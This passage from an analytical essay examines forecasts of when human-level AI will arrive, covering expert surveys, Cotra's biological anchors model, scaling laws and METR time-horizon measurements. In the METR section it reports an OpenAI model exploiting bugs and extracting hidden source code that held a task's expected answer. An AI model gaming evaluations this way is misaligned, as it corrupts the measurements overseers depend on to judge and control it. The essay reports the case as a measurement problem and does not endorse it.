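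The preprint of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) also suggests that the word "occupations" may have made people think of physical work. Robots lag behind software, but the respondents didn't expect them to lag by a century. They gave AI an even chance of being able to wire a new house within 17 years. In 2016, respondents had expected machines to match surgeons by 2053.

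The order of the questions is a better explanation. Before giving a date for all occupations, respondents had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then name a job they thought would be among the last to be automated. This probably brought to mind obstacles that the abstract phrase "every task" did not. The results for their own profession fit this explanation. In 2016 the median time until machines could replace AI researchers ranged from 80 to 124 years, depending on where respondents had studied. Yet respondents to the same survey gave an even chance of machines doing every task within 45 years, which is inconsistent because "every task" includes the work of AI researchers.

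Carelessness can't be the whole explanation either, because careless mistakes would usually scatter in both directions, and this gap had the same direction in three surveys with randomly assigned questions. Some answers were certainly odd, though. A few people gave such large numbers that the mean time until a 50% chance of full automation was about 784,000 years. Whether a question fixes the probability or the period has a similarly consistent effect. In 2023, people asked how many years it would take for HLMI to reach given probabilities put an even chance 17 years away, while people asked how probable HLMI was within given periods put it 34 years away.

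In each case, most respondents probably had no settled date in mind and worked one out when asked, so the wording influenced their answers. It is hard to say which wording produces the better forecast. Thinking through particular jobs might correct a careless first guess, or it might make people dwell on difficulties that a general method would overcome all at once. Grace and colleagues also asked researchers how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area had covered since they joined it. Projecting that pace forward gave a median of 19 years, which supports the task date. But HLMI requires success in the slowest area too, and a median doesn't show how long that area will take.

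Philosophers who cite only the date for tasks are therefore reporting the earlier of two answers to almost the same question. Bales and colleagues do this. Adamczewski looked at 20 works that cite the 2023 survey and found that seven gave at least one of the two dates, and six of those seven gave only the task date.

The choice of wording matters for the arrival premise. The published curves put the chance by 2100, the deadline in Dung's argument, at somewhat less than 80% for tasks and somewhat less than 50% for occupations. By 2070, the deadline in Carlsmith's, the chance is above 50% for tasks but between 20% and 50% for occupations. The survey supports taking arrival this century seriously under either wording, but it does not clearly support a figure as precise as Carlsmith's 65%.

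### The shift of 2023

Between 2016 and 2022, the forecast date for AI being able to do every task moved one year earlier. Over the next fourteen months it moved up by another 13 years, from 2060 to 2047, and the date for AI being able to automate every occupation moved up by 48 years, from 2164 to 2116. Grace and colleagues had expanded the survey from two publication venues to six, but respondents from the original two gave very similar answers to the rest, so the larger range of venues doesn't explain the change.

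The obvious cause is ChatGPT, which OpenAI released between the two surveys. But respondents seem to have become more optimistic about AI in general, rather than to have learned something specific from ChatGPT. In both years they also estimated when AI would be able to do 32 narrower tasks. These dates moved earlier by only one year on average, and eleven of them moved later. If researchers had revised their forecasts piece by piece, we would expect the dates for particular abilities to have moved more.

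The change could still be reasonable. A system that does many things moderately well could be evidence that one general method will work, even if it isn't evidence of when robots will fold laundry. But the date moved by thirteen years in fourteen months, so it is not a stable measurement and could move again in either direction. The survey is also old by the standards of the field. Grace ran another edition in 2024 and wrote in October 2025 that its results were coming soon, but the blog of AI Impacts, the organisation behind the surveys, still listed none in May 2026.

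### Newer panels and prediction platforms

The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a standing panel of AI scientists, economists, industry and policy specialists, and "superforecasters", people with an exceptional record in forecasting contests. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports the panel's first results. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports its answers about AGI from April and May 2026.

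AGI here means a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks. It must cost no more than five times as much as human labour. This standard is easier to meet than Grace and colleagues' definition of HLMI because it excludes physical work, allows some failures and lets the machine cost more than human workers.

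The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that such a system exists. If this happens, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. These dates are conditional, so they can't be compared directly with Grace's 2047. Multiplying the experts' medians gives a rough unconditional forecast of 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, which puts an even chance in the late 2050s. So in 2026 this panel gave a later date for an easier milestone than the researchers of 2023 had given for a harder one, despite about two and a half years of fast progress in between. The groups and the wording differed, though, and the gap between the forecasts for tasks and occupations shows that wording alone can shift a date by decades.

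The panel's forecast for 2070, a little over 60%, is close to Carlsmith's 65% partly by coincidence, because Carlsmith's figure is for APS systems. These need strategic awareness and the ability to plan, but they don't need to match professionals in every occupation.

The question also asks what a panel will believe, which could differ from what exists because experts might recognise AGI late or argue about it for years. An earlier question of this type caused confusion. The institute described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI by 2030 and asked what percentage of the panel would choose each as the best match when the time came. It then reported the answers as the probabilities of the scenarios. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) pointed out that the expected share of the panel choosing a scenario is different from the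 scenario's probability. Someone who was certain of moderate progress, but expected a quarter of the panel to call it rapid, would answer 25% for "rapid" while believing that its probability was zero. The institute corrected the wording, as a comment under its post *Introducing LEAP* (2025) acknowledges. The AGI question avoids this error because it asks directly for the probability that a majority will agree.

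Prediction platforms give earlier dates. On Metaculus, a website that combines forecasts from anyone who registers, the median date for AGI was 2039 at one point in 2023, 2032 in January 2024 and 2031 in 2025. Metaculus decides its AGI questions by a list of specific tests, some involving robotics, so a system could pass them without being able to replace every worker. Its forecasters also choose which questions to answer, and people who expect AGI soon may be more interested in these. The same is probably true of an online survey by a group of forecasters, described in the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. Its respondents gave a median date of 2030 for AI that is better than humans at every cognitive task.

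Sarma and colleagues argue that surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power have all moved towards earlier dates, and that agreement between independent methods strengthens the evidence. The methods do agree over five years, but they are not very independent, because their users saw the same products appear and often read one another's forecasts. The movement has also been unsteady. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* (2026) follows a set of individual forecasters and finds that only one of them moved to an earlier date during 2025. Between January and April 2026, everyone in the set who revised a forecast moved earlier.

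In 2025 a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence asked whether scaling up current approaches would produce AGI, and about three-quarters of respondents thought it unlikely or very unlikely. This counts against Dung's argument from larger language models, but less against the arrival premise, since someone can doubt that scaling is enough and still expect researchers to find the missing ideas by 2070.

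### How accurate have the forecasts been?

Nobody can yet score a forecast of HLMI, but narrower forecasts provide some evidence. In 2023, researchers gave AI an even chance of proving theorems fit for top mathematics journals by 2045. They gave it the same chance of solving a long-standing open problem by 2050, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions that each carry a million-dollar prize. In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave a median 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, or substantially help solve one, by 2040.

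Assessments of AI's mathematical ability can go out of date within months. As Grace and colleagues note, the *AI Index*, a report that tracks AI progress, still placed AI behind humans in competition-level mathematics in April 2024. Three months later, DeepMind's AlphaProof reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Olympiad problems are much easier than research mathematics, but such quick progress is a reason to be cautious about forecast dates that are decades away.

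Even milestones with much earlier dates can be hard to score. The researchers expected that by 2028 AI would be able to build a payment-processing website from scratch and fine-tune a language model. Current coding agents can very probably do both. But a milestone counts as feasible if a leading laboratory could reach it within a year by trying, so people can disagree about whether it is feasible even when nobody has demonstrated the exact task.

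Experts have underestimated AI's progress in programming. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expected the best AI to solve 33% of the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, by the end of 2030. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% on one set of these problems soon after the survey closed. In spring 2026 the panel also forecast the length of the longest software tasks that AI would complete 80% of the time by the end of the year, with length measured by how long the tasks take a skilled person. The experts' median was 3.4 hours, and a model from Anthropic reached 3.1 hours on 8 May, three days before the survey closed.

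These examples suggest that experts have recently predicted progress that was too slow, but there is a selection effect. If researchers predict a milestone for 2050, we may learn in 2026 that the date was too late, but we can't learn that it was too early until after 2050. Any long-range forecasts we already know are wrong must therefore have underestimated AI. Some forecasts may also have been too early. Grace and colleagues compared forecasts for 18 tasks with those from their 2016 survey, and researchers in the more recent surveys gave later dates for 15 of them, which suggests that progress on many of these tasks was slower than expected.

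Forecasts with a short, fixed deadline are a fairer test, because they can turn out too high or too low. In the AI Futures Project's survey about 2025, the combined forecast was roughly right on benchmark scores, but it underestimated AI companies' revenue growth and overestimated public attention to AI.

This is little help in predicting the arrival date. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compared the people in that survey who expected HLMI by 2030 with those who expected it later. The second group did slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant. People can agree about what AI will score next year and still disagree by decades about when it will outperform humans at everything, so a good record on the first question doesn't show whom to believe on the second.

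## What do trends in computing power show?

Besides surveying people about when AI will reach a milestone, forecasters can estimate how much computation it would take to train such an AI, project how much people will be able to afford, and find when the affordable amount reaches the required amount. The best-known calculation of this kind is in Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), and both Carlsmith and Dung use it. In an interview, AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), Cotra described transformative AI (TAI) as AI that would make the economy grow about ten times faster.

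As Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* explains, Cotra treats computing power as the key bottleneck, and so uses the date when training becomes affordable as a proxy for when transformative AI arrives. This suits Dung's first premise, which is also about what humanity could build. Cotra acknowledges that the model leaves out events that might halt normal research.

### How the biological anchors model works

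Cotra started with the human brain's computing power. The central estimate, which draws on an earlier report by Carlsmith, was about 10^15 FLOP per second (FLOP are floating-point operations, a computer's basic arithmetic steps). Cotra assumed that a transformative model would need ten times as many, 10^16, because engineers' designs seemed cruder than the brain's. Judging by the neural networks of 2020, a model of that size would have about 3 × 10^14 parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), slightly fewer than the brain has synapses.

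The next step is to get from running the model to training it. Cotra used the formula

$$\text{training FLOP} = F \times H \times K P^{\alpha}$$

where $F$ is the FLOP needed for one second of thinking at human speed and $P$ is the number of parameters. $KP^{\alpha}$ is the number of data points that a model of that size needs. $H$, the "effective horizon", is how many seconds the model must think before it gets one useful piece of feedback. For predicting the next word it is about a second. For learning to run a company it could be months or years.

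For a brain-sized model, Cotra's median was about 22 trillion data points. With a horizon of 32 seconds, the total is 10^16 × 32 × 2.2 × 10^13, or about 7 × 10^30 FLOP. With a horizon of one year it is a million times larger. Cotra called the horizon the biggest source of uncertainty and split the brain-sized network into three hypotheses, with short, medium and long horizons. Three further anchors use different comparisons:

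| Anchor | Comparison | Training FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | a brain's computation from birth to adulthood | 10^24, before upward adjustment | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | brain-sized network, feedback within seconds or minutes | about 10^31 | 20% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | the same, feedback within hours or days | between the short and long figures | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | the same, feedback after months or years | up to about 10^38 | 15% |
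| Genome | as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | about 10^33 | 10% |
| Evolution | all nervous systems in evolutionary history | about 10^41 | 10% |

The remaining 10% covers the possibility that every anchor is much too low. Cotra also reduced the probability of the lowest figures, because if so little compute were enough, someone would probably have built transformative AI already. Training GPT-3, the largest language model of 2020, took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, close to the unadjusted lifetime anchor.

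The result is a probability distribution over the FLOP required with the methods of 2020. Call this quantity $R$. The chance that training is affordable by year $y$ is then

$$P(R \le D_y \times E_y \times A_y)$$

where $D_y$ is how many dollars someone would spend on one training run, $E_y$ is how many FLOP a dollar buys, and $A_y$ is how far better algorithms have cut the requirement since 2020. Cotra expected spending to rise steeply at first and eventually level off at about 1% of the largest economy's output. A dollar would buy twice as much computation every two and a half years, and algorithms would become twice as efficient at about the same rate. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, the model gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

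### How quickly a gap closes

A simpler calculation shows which inputs matter most. If affordable compute grows by the same factor every year, then

$$\text{years to arrival} = \frac{\log(\text{required compute}/\text{current compute})}{\log(\text{annual growth factor})}$$

If the required amount of computing power is ten million times the current amount, reaching it would take about 12 years at fourfold annual growth, or about 40 years at 1.5-fold annual growth.

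If the anchor is wrong and the gap is ten times wider, the date moves back by less than two years at fourfold annual growth but by almost six at 1.5-fold growth. Errors in the growth rate compound every year, unlike errors in the estimated requirement. The assumptions about growth did more to determine the date in Cotra's model, though much of the debate about the model concerned whether nematode brains or human childhoods were sensible comparisons.

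### How fast the inputs have grown

Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a retrospective from February 2026, compares Cotra's inputs with Epoch AI's measurements and projections. Cotra came fairly close on spending and hardware prices, an impressive result given how few people foresaw the boom in data centres. The large error concerned algorithms. Cotra expected their efficiency to improve by about 30% a year, and it roughly tripled each year. As a result, "effective compute", computing power multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, grew 10.7-fold a year, compared with an expected 3.6-fold. (By coincidence, computing power alone also grew 3.6-fold.)

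*Takeoff speeds update* finds an even larger gap. It reruns a later model by Tom Davidson, who extended Cotra's approach to include AI that speeds up AI research, and puts growth at about 12-fold a year, compared with about 2.5-fold in the original model. The 2.5-fold forecast fits Cotra's result better. According to the retrospective, Cotra's model crosses about twelve factors of ten in effective compute, which would take average growth of about 2.4-fold a year between 2020 and 2052. Steady 3.6-fold growth would have put the median in the early 2040s, so Cotra must have expected growth to slow.

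The estimate for algorithms was so low because Cotra relied mainly on a study of image recognition, then assumed slower progress for transformative AI. The study found that the computation needed to match AlexNet, a leading system of 2012, had halved every 16 months. Cotra expected slower progress for transformative AI because researchers can optimise directly for a narrow benchmark but not for a system that nobody has built. This reasoning was sensible, but AlexNet's task had become easy by then, and efficiency improves much faster on tasks at the frontier. Cotra had also acknowledged doing "very little research" on this input.

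More recent estimates agree fairly well with one another. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares three, in which the computation needed for a given level of performance halves every six to eight months, roughly a three- to fourfold gain each year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* also finds gains of several-fold a year in the literature on pre-training, the main phase in which a model learns from text. But these figures describe how quickly computation requirements fall for something a model has already done. Cotra worried about a system that doesn't exist yet, and faster progress on language models doesn't remove that worry.

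The supply of AI chips has grown more slowly than the computing power used in training runs. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has doubled about every nine months since 2024, or grown 2.5-fold a year. Individual suppliers can grow faster for a while. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Broadcom's shipments of TPUs, the AI chips that Google designs, doubled in computing power between the second and third quarters of 2026. But the largest training run can grow faster than the chip supply only by running for longer or using a larger share of the chips. If such a run used 1% of the supply and grew 3.6-fold a year while the supply grew 2.5-fold, it would need the entire supply within about 13 years.

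The table applies the simple formula to these rates. The first row is the average growth implied by the projection Dung takes from Cotra.

| Annual growth | What grows at this rate | Years for 7 orders of magnitude | Years for 10 | Years for 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.36-fold | Dung's projection, 2025 to 2100 | 53 | 75 | 90 |
| 2.5-fold | computing power of AI chips sold | 18 | 25 | 30 |
| 3.6-fold | training compute, measured | 13 | 18 | 22 |
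| 10.7-fold | effective compute, measured | 7 | 10 | 12 |

At the measured rate, effective compute would pass the short-horizon anchor around the end of 2027 and even the evolution anchor by about 2037. Both the retrospective and *Takeoff speeds update* report that Davidson's model, with the new inputs, gives a date of about 2030. These dates assume that the trend continues, but shortages of data, power or money could slow it.

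The retrospective goes too far when it also concludes that Cotra's original median is "no longer plausible". The measurements show that the inputs grew faster than Cotra expected, but nobody has yet observed the output, transformative AI. If effective compute passes 10^31 and transformative AI doesn't follow, the short-horizon anchor will have been too low, and one of the later dates could still be right.

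### Cotra's revisions

Cotra has also moved to earlier dates. In 2020, Cotra's personal forecast was close to the model's, with a median of about 2050 and a 15% chance by 2036. In 2022, Cotra changed the median to 2040 and the chance by 2036 to 35%. One reason was that a dollar in 2020 had bought nearly ten times as much computation as the model assumed. Cotra had also come to think that training with short horizons might be enough.

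The most important reason for the ten-year shift was that Cotra lowered the bar for what the AI had to do. Cotra had originally pictured AI that could do almost everything a remote worker does, especially in science. By 2022, AI that automated most of the work of AI research seemed sufficient, because it could then help to build the rest. Part of the shift therefore comes from a change in what Cotra was forecasting, and philosophers who treat the two medians as estimates of the same event will overstate how much the evidence changed. However, the lower bar is closer to what the arrival premise needs, because scientific research is one of the domains that count towards Dung's PAI.

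By 2026 Cotra's forecasts relied much less on biology and came mostly from watching what current systems could do. In an interview with Robert Wiblin that February, Cotra expected AI to automate AI research in the early 2030s. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), a post on Cotra's blog Planned Obsolescence, gives a 10% chance that this will happen by the end of 2026 and describes forecasts of software skills from a month earlier as much too conservative.

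### Are the anchors arbitrary?

Holden Karnofsky, then a head of Open Philanthropy, argues in Cold Takes' *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* that the model is useful for setting limits. He is responding to the suspicion that a model whose inputs range from 10^24 to 10^41 could give any date at all. Even someone who trusts none of the anchors might accept that AI should not need more computation than evolution used, and that this amount could become affordable within a century or so.

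The upper limit is less certain than it looks. Cotra counted only the operations inside animals' nervous systems, but evolution also needed an environment for the animals to live in. If engineers had to simulate a rich environment too, the total could be many orders of magnitude higher. In practice, though, engineers can skip most of what evolution did by training on text that humans have already written. These two errors are unlikely to cancel out.

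Cotra's method of combining the anchors is also open to question. It treats them as rival hypotheses and averages their probabilities. *Roodman's thoughts on biological anchors* points to a Bayesian alternative for estimates of the same quantity, which gives more weight to the more precise ones. Suppose one anchor gives 10^31 FLOP and another 10^37, each with a standard deviation of three orders of magnitude. Both methods centre on 10^34, but averaging gives a standard deviation of about 4.2 orders of magnitude and the Bayesian method about 2.1. The Bayesian method makes sense if the anchors are independent measurements of one quantity. Cotra's are guesses about which comparison is relevant, and most of them share the same estimate of the brain's computing power, so the wider distribution seems to reflect the uncertainty better.

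Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing advocate of work on AI risk, rejected the whole approach in an essay subtitled "The Trick That Never Works". He argued that the computation biology used is no guide to what engineers need, because they will use different methods. He also expected methods to change too much for the difference to count as a gain in efficiency. Nobody in 1900 could have built a modern aeroplane by spending more on the techniques of the day. Karnofsky replied that most of the critique targets assumptions about AI development that Cotra's report explicitly avoids.

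Progress since then has come largely from more computation and steadily better algorithms, which favours Cotra on one point. But Yudkowsky also argued that AI would arrive before the 2050s either way, because people would find something else if deep learning didn't succeed sooner. That reason is weak, since effort doesn't guarantee a discovery by any particular date. Still, his objection to biological comparisons doesn't support the view that AI will take a long time. If the comparisons are worthless, the true date could be earlier than Cotra's as easily as later.

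Cotra's forecast assumed that the data an AI model needs grows as the 0.8 power of its size. In 2022, work on a model called Chinchilla showed that for the most efficient training, data should grow in direct proportion to size. Commenters on Cotra's *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022) noted that a brain-sized model would then need more data, which makes the forecast later. It is strange for the discovery of a more efficient way to train good models to delay AI, and this happens because the forecast fixes the model's size by comparison with the brain. One commenter suggested that much smaller networks might match humans if they had more data, since a brain cannot easily get more data than a lifetime provides.

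Forecasters have since kept the half of the model that worked better, its projection of effective compute. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) describes the AI Futures Project's model, which still makes this projection but uses the length of the software tasks that AI can complete to estimate how much effective compute is required.

### What Dung takes from the model

Most of these objections don't apply to Dung's argument, which doesn't use the anchors. Dung takes only the projection of ten more orders of magnitude by 2100 and adds that if scaling up current models is enough for AGI, people can build it by then.

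The projection is modest because it requires training compute to grow an average of 1.36-fold a year, and compute has recently grown 3.6-fold a year. If that pace lasted only until 2043, compute would grow by the full ten orders of magnitude, and the projection would be met even if growth then stopped for the rest of the century.

The conditional is harder to defend, because "scaling suffices" doesn't specify how much scaling. Without the anchors, Dung has an estimate of how much computing power will be available, but not of how much is needed. Applying the measured growth to GPT-3 gives roughly 10^26 FLOP for the largest training runs of 2025, and ten more orders of magnitude would bring that to 10^36. That exceeds the short-horizon and genome anchors but falls short of the highest long-horizon figure and the evolution anchor, unless better algorithms make up the difference. Dung therefore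 needs the stronger claim that ten orders of magnitude are enough, and the evidence for it has to come from how scaling affects models.

### What ten orders of magnitude would do to prediction error

Dung cites Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. They trained language models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters on web pages and measured how well each predicted the next token, a word or piece of a word. The measure of error, the loss, is lower when the model gives the correct token a higher probability. When data was plentiful and the model had the best size for its compute, the loss followed

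$$L(C) = \left(\frac{C_c}{C}\right)^{0.050}$$

where $C$ is training compute and $C_c$ is a constant, about 3.1 × 10^8 petaflop-days. (A petaflop-day is 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP.) The exponent is small, so improvement is expensive. Ten times as much compute multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or 0.89, a reduction of 11%. Ten orders of magnitude multiply it by 10^−0.5, or 0.32, a reduction of 68%.

At GPT-3's scale, about 3,500 petaflop-days, the formula gives a loss of 1.77, which means the model typically assigns the correct token a probability of 17% (the geometric mean, $e^{-1.77}$). With ten billion times as much compute, the loss would be 0.56 and the typical probability 57%.

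That last figure is almost certainly too optimistic. The trend held over eight orders of magnitude of compute, and the calculation extends it far beyond them. Kaplan and colleagues themselves note that the curve must flatten before the loss reaches zero, since nobody can predict every next word. As *Scaling Laws for Linear Complexity Language Models* (2024) explains, later researchers fitted the data better by adding a constant:

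$$L(C) = \epsilon + \left(\frac{C_0}{C}\right)^{\alpha}$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the unpredictability of text itself, which no amount of training can remove. If $\epsilon$ were 1.5, for example, a model with a loss of 1.77 could lower its loss by at most about 15%, however large it became.

Such a model could still have much to learn. Most tokens are easy to predict or are matters of chance, so the few that depend on difficult reasoning have little effect on the average loss. A small fall in the loss could reflect a large gain in reasoning or better recall of obscure facts. The formula can't be used to tell which has happened, and no value of the loss marks the point where a model becomes an AGI. Dung concedes that the scaling laws cover only the prediction task and can't be used to predict gains in other abilities, and therefore bases the case for AGI on the benchmark results.

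Kaplan and colleagues also measured the loss over passages of only 1,024 tokens, a page or two of text. To disempower humanity, an AI would presumably have to be able to pursue plans over months while people tried to stop it. Cotra faced the same question of whether training on short passages can produce that ability when choosing the effective horizon. This question accounts for about seven orders of magnitude of Cotra's uncertainty.

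## What does the progress of language models since 2022 show?

In making the case for AGI from benchmark results, Dung relies on the record of OpenAI's models, from GPT-1 (2018) to GPT-4 (2023). The reasoning takes only a few sentences in the original. In steps, it goes:

1. As language models have grown, they have improved at nearly every ability of interest.
2. Nobody has identified an important ability that doesn't improve with scale.
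3. The gap between GPT-1 and GPT-4 seems a lot larger than the gap between GPT-4 and human-level reasoning.
4. It would therefore be quite a coincidence if improvement stopped just short of human level.
5. So the best-supported hypothesis is that further scaling will lead to AGI.

Dung uses "scale" to mean the number of parameters, the amount of training data and the training compute. In a footnote, Dung adds that the algorithms may change, as long as AGI needs no "foundational conceptual breakthrough".

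### Did every ability improve with scale?

The first step is well supported, and researchers have looked hard for exceptions. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie et al., 2023) describes a contest that offered prizes for tasks on which larger models do worse. The organizers accepted eleven. When Google researchers tried the same tasks on a bigger model, performance still fell with size on only four.

A paper that Dung cites in the models' favour fits the second step less well. In *Measuring and Narrowing the Compositionality Gap in Language Models*, Press and colleagues (2022) asked GPT-3 models questions that combine two facts, such as who won a golf tournament in the year a certain singer was born. They measured how often a model that gave both facts correctly still got the combined question wrong. Larger models got more of the individual facts right, but this failure rate stayed at about 40%, so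 scale alone had not improved their ability to combine facts. Using the models differently, by having them write out the intermediate steps before answering, did lower the rate.

Dung also cites Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, as do Cappelen and colleagues. Wei, Tay and colleagues call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. For example, GPT-3 models got almost no three-digit additions right until they had about 13 billion parameters, and then improved sharply.

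Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that such jumps come from how researchers score answers. Suppose a model gets each of an answer's ten parts right with probability $p$, independently. The chance that the whole answer is right is $p^{10}$. As $p$ rises from 50% to 80% to 95%, this chance goes from 0.1% to 11% to 60%. A steady improvement looks sudden if only perfect answers count. Schaeffer and colleagues found that more than 92% of the apparent jumps in a large collection of tasks involved just two scoring rules, and that many of the jumps disappeared under scoring that gave partial credit.

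This explains the shape of the curves, but the abilities are still real. A model that adds correctly is useful in a way that one that gets nine digits out of ten right is not. Du and colleagues (2024) also compared models by prediction error instead of size and found thresholds even with smoother scoring, so the dispute isn't fully settled.

Dung's argument can hold whether abilities appear suddenly or grow smoothly, but it can't rely on both. If abilities appear without warning, their absence from current models is weak evidence that larger models will lack them, but nobody can forecast when they will come. Forecasters can extrapolate abilities that grow smoothly, but then defenders can't answer every objection by suggesting that the missing ability might suddenly emerge.

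### How far was GPT-4 from human level?

The third step compares two gaps, so it needs a scale to measure them. The step is plainly right on some benchmarks. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, guessing gives 25%, GPT-4 scored 86%, and the exam's designers estimated that experts would score about 90%.

Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, objects to comparisons of this kind because benchmark scores can show which of two models is better but not how much better it is. One degree Celsius is always the same difference in temperature, but one more point on a benchmark may reflect a tiny gain in ability or an enormous one. Combining benchmarks doesn't solve this problem. Epoch AI merges many of them into a single index, and Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra leads Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 by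 166 to 164. On software engineering alone, Fable leads by 167 to 164, but neither comparison measures how far the models are from human ability.

Time is a better unit for Dung's purpose, because it can describe work done by people as well as by machines. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, uses it in this way. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, timed skilled people on software tasks and then gave the same tasks to AI agents, models that can use tools and act over many steps. For each model they fitted a curve of the form

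$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where $t$ is how long the task takes a person and $\beta$ is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The model's time horizon, $h$, is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. It measures difficulty, and is not the length of time an agent can keep working. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* shows why the difference matters: the 2026 paper points out that repeated failures can turn a task of twenty operations into one of eighty, so a long run may be a sign of errors.

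METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* tracks models since 2019. GPT-2 had a horizon of about 2 seconds and GPT-4 had one of about 5 minutes, a difference of roughly seven doublings. METR has no figure for GPT-1. Going from 5 minutes to an eight-hour working day takes another six or seven doublings, and going from 5 minutes to a working month takes about eleven. If human-level reasoning includes finishing a month-long project, then on this scale GPT-4 was further from human level in 2023 than from GPT-2, and Dung's third step was false when it was written.

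Most of the gap has closed since. The best model had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues 2026) reports horizons of up to 27 hours in November 2026, on new and harder tasks with checkable answers. The horizon is also doubling faster. Kwa and colleagues estimated a doubling time of seven months since 2019, and METR now estimates about 3.6 months. At that pace, the horizon would reach a working month around September 2027. In 2025, Kwa and colleagues predicted that this would take up to five years.

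The longest horizons are the least certain. As of January 2026, METR (2026) had timed humans on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and had estimated the times for the rest. Claude Opus 4.6, released the next month, had a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5 to 66. Cotra had forecast a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, but after this result guessed in Planned Obsolescence that the year-end horizon would exceed 100 hours. The November figure is much closer to the first forecast, though the new tasks are harder than the ones Cotra had in mind.

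Cheating complicates the measurement too. METR (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol exploited bugs or broke the rules more often than any public model METR had tested with the same set-up. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The model's measured horizon depended heavily on how the evaluators counted such runs.

A 50% success rate is also low for an AI attempting something dangerous. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) notes that the task length for 80% success is about a quarter of the length for 50%, which corresponds to $\beta = 1$ in the formula above. If the same value applied to a model with a 27-hour horizon, it would succeed 90% of the time on three-hour tasks, but 99% of the time only on tasks of about 16 minutes. However, agents' failures are concentrated in particular tasks. On tasks of about two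 hours, METR found that a GPT-5 agent always succeeded at a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An agent that knew which tasks it could do, and attempted only those, would be much more reliable than its average success rate suggests.

The tasks are also tidier than most work. They are self-contained, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. The people METR timed were new to the project. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole result. Nobody in these tests tried to stop the agent, but people would if it tried to take control of anything.

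### Would stopping there be a coincidence?

Dung's fourth step depends on how large the remaining gap is compared with the one already crossed. Suppose that a trend has covered a distance $a$, and that we have no idea what fraction of its total length this is. If every fraction is equally likely, the chance that the trend stops within a further distance $b$ is

$$\frac{b}{a+b}$$

For MMLU scores in 2023, the rule gives about a 6% chance that progress would stop short of experts, so stopping there would be a real coincidence. For time horizons, measured in doublings, it gives a chance of nearly 50% of stopping short of a day's work and 60% of stopping short of a month's. With a horizon of 27 hours, the chance of stopping short of a month's work falls to about 14%. The rule is crude, but it shows that the strength of Dung's argument depends almost entirely on the choice of scale, and that the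 argument has become considerably stronger since 2023.

Language models learn from text that people wrote, so perhaps they can't get much better than the people who wrote it. In that case, it wouldn't be a coincidence if their progress stopped near human level. Dung replies that models have advantages such as speed and a larger working memory, so they should learn to reason better than humans even from human text. This is plausible, and recent results in mathematics support it. It is less convincing for skills such as political judgement, where developers have no better standard than human opinion to train against.

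Dung also treats progress as movement along a single line. But AGI covers many capacities, and progress in each could stop at a different point. With ten independent capacities, each with a 10% chance of stalling below human level, there would be a 65% chance that at least one stalled. Real capacities are not independent, which lowers this figure, and Dung's first premise requires only PAI, so it might hold even if a few capacities stalled.

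### Mathematics and paid work in 2026

Some of the most striking evidence comes from mathematics. In July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of the top tier of FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a score of 98%. Models have also solved problems that no one had solved before. *Live Science* reported in September that about 10,000 of OpenAI's agents had found a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, in 88 hours, or about a hundred years of continuous work by one agent. According to *Understanding AI*, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November that was found with the company's model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step.

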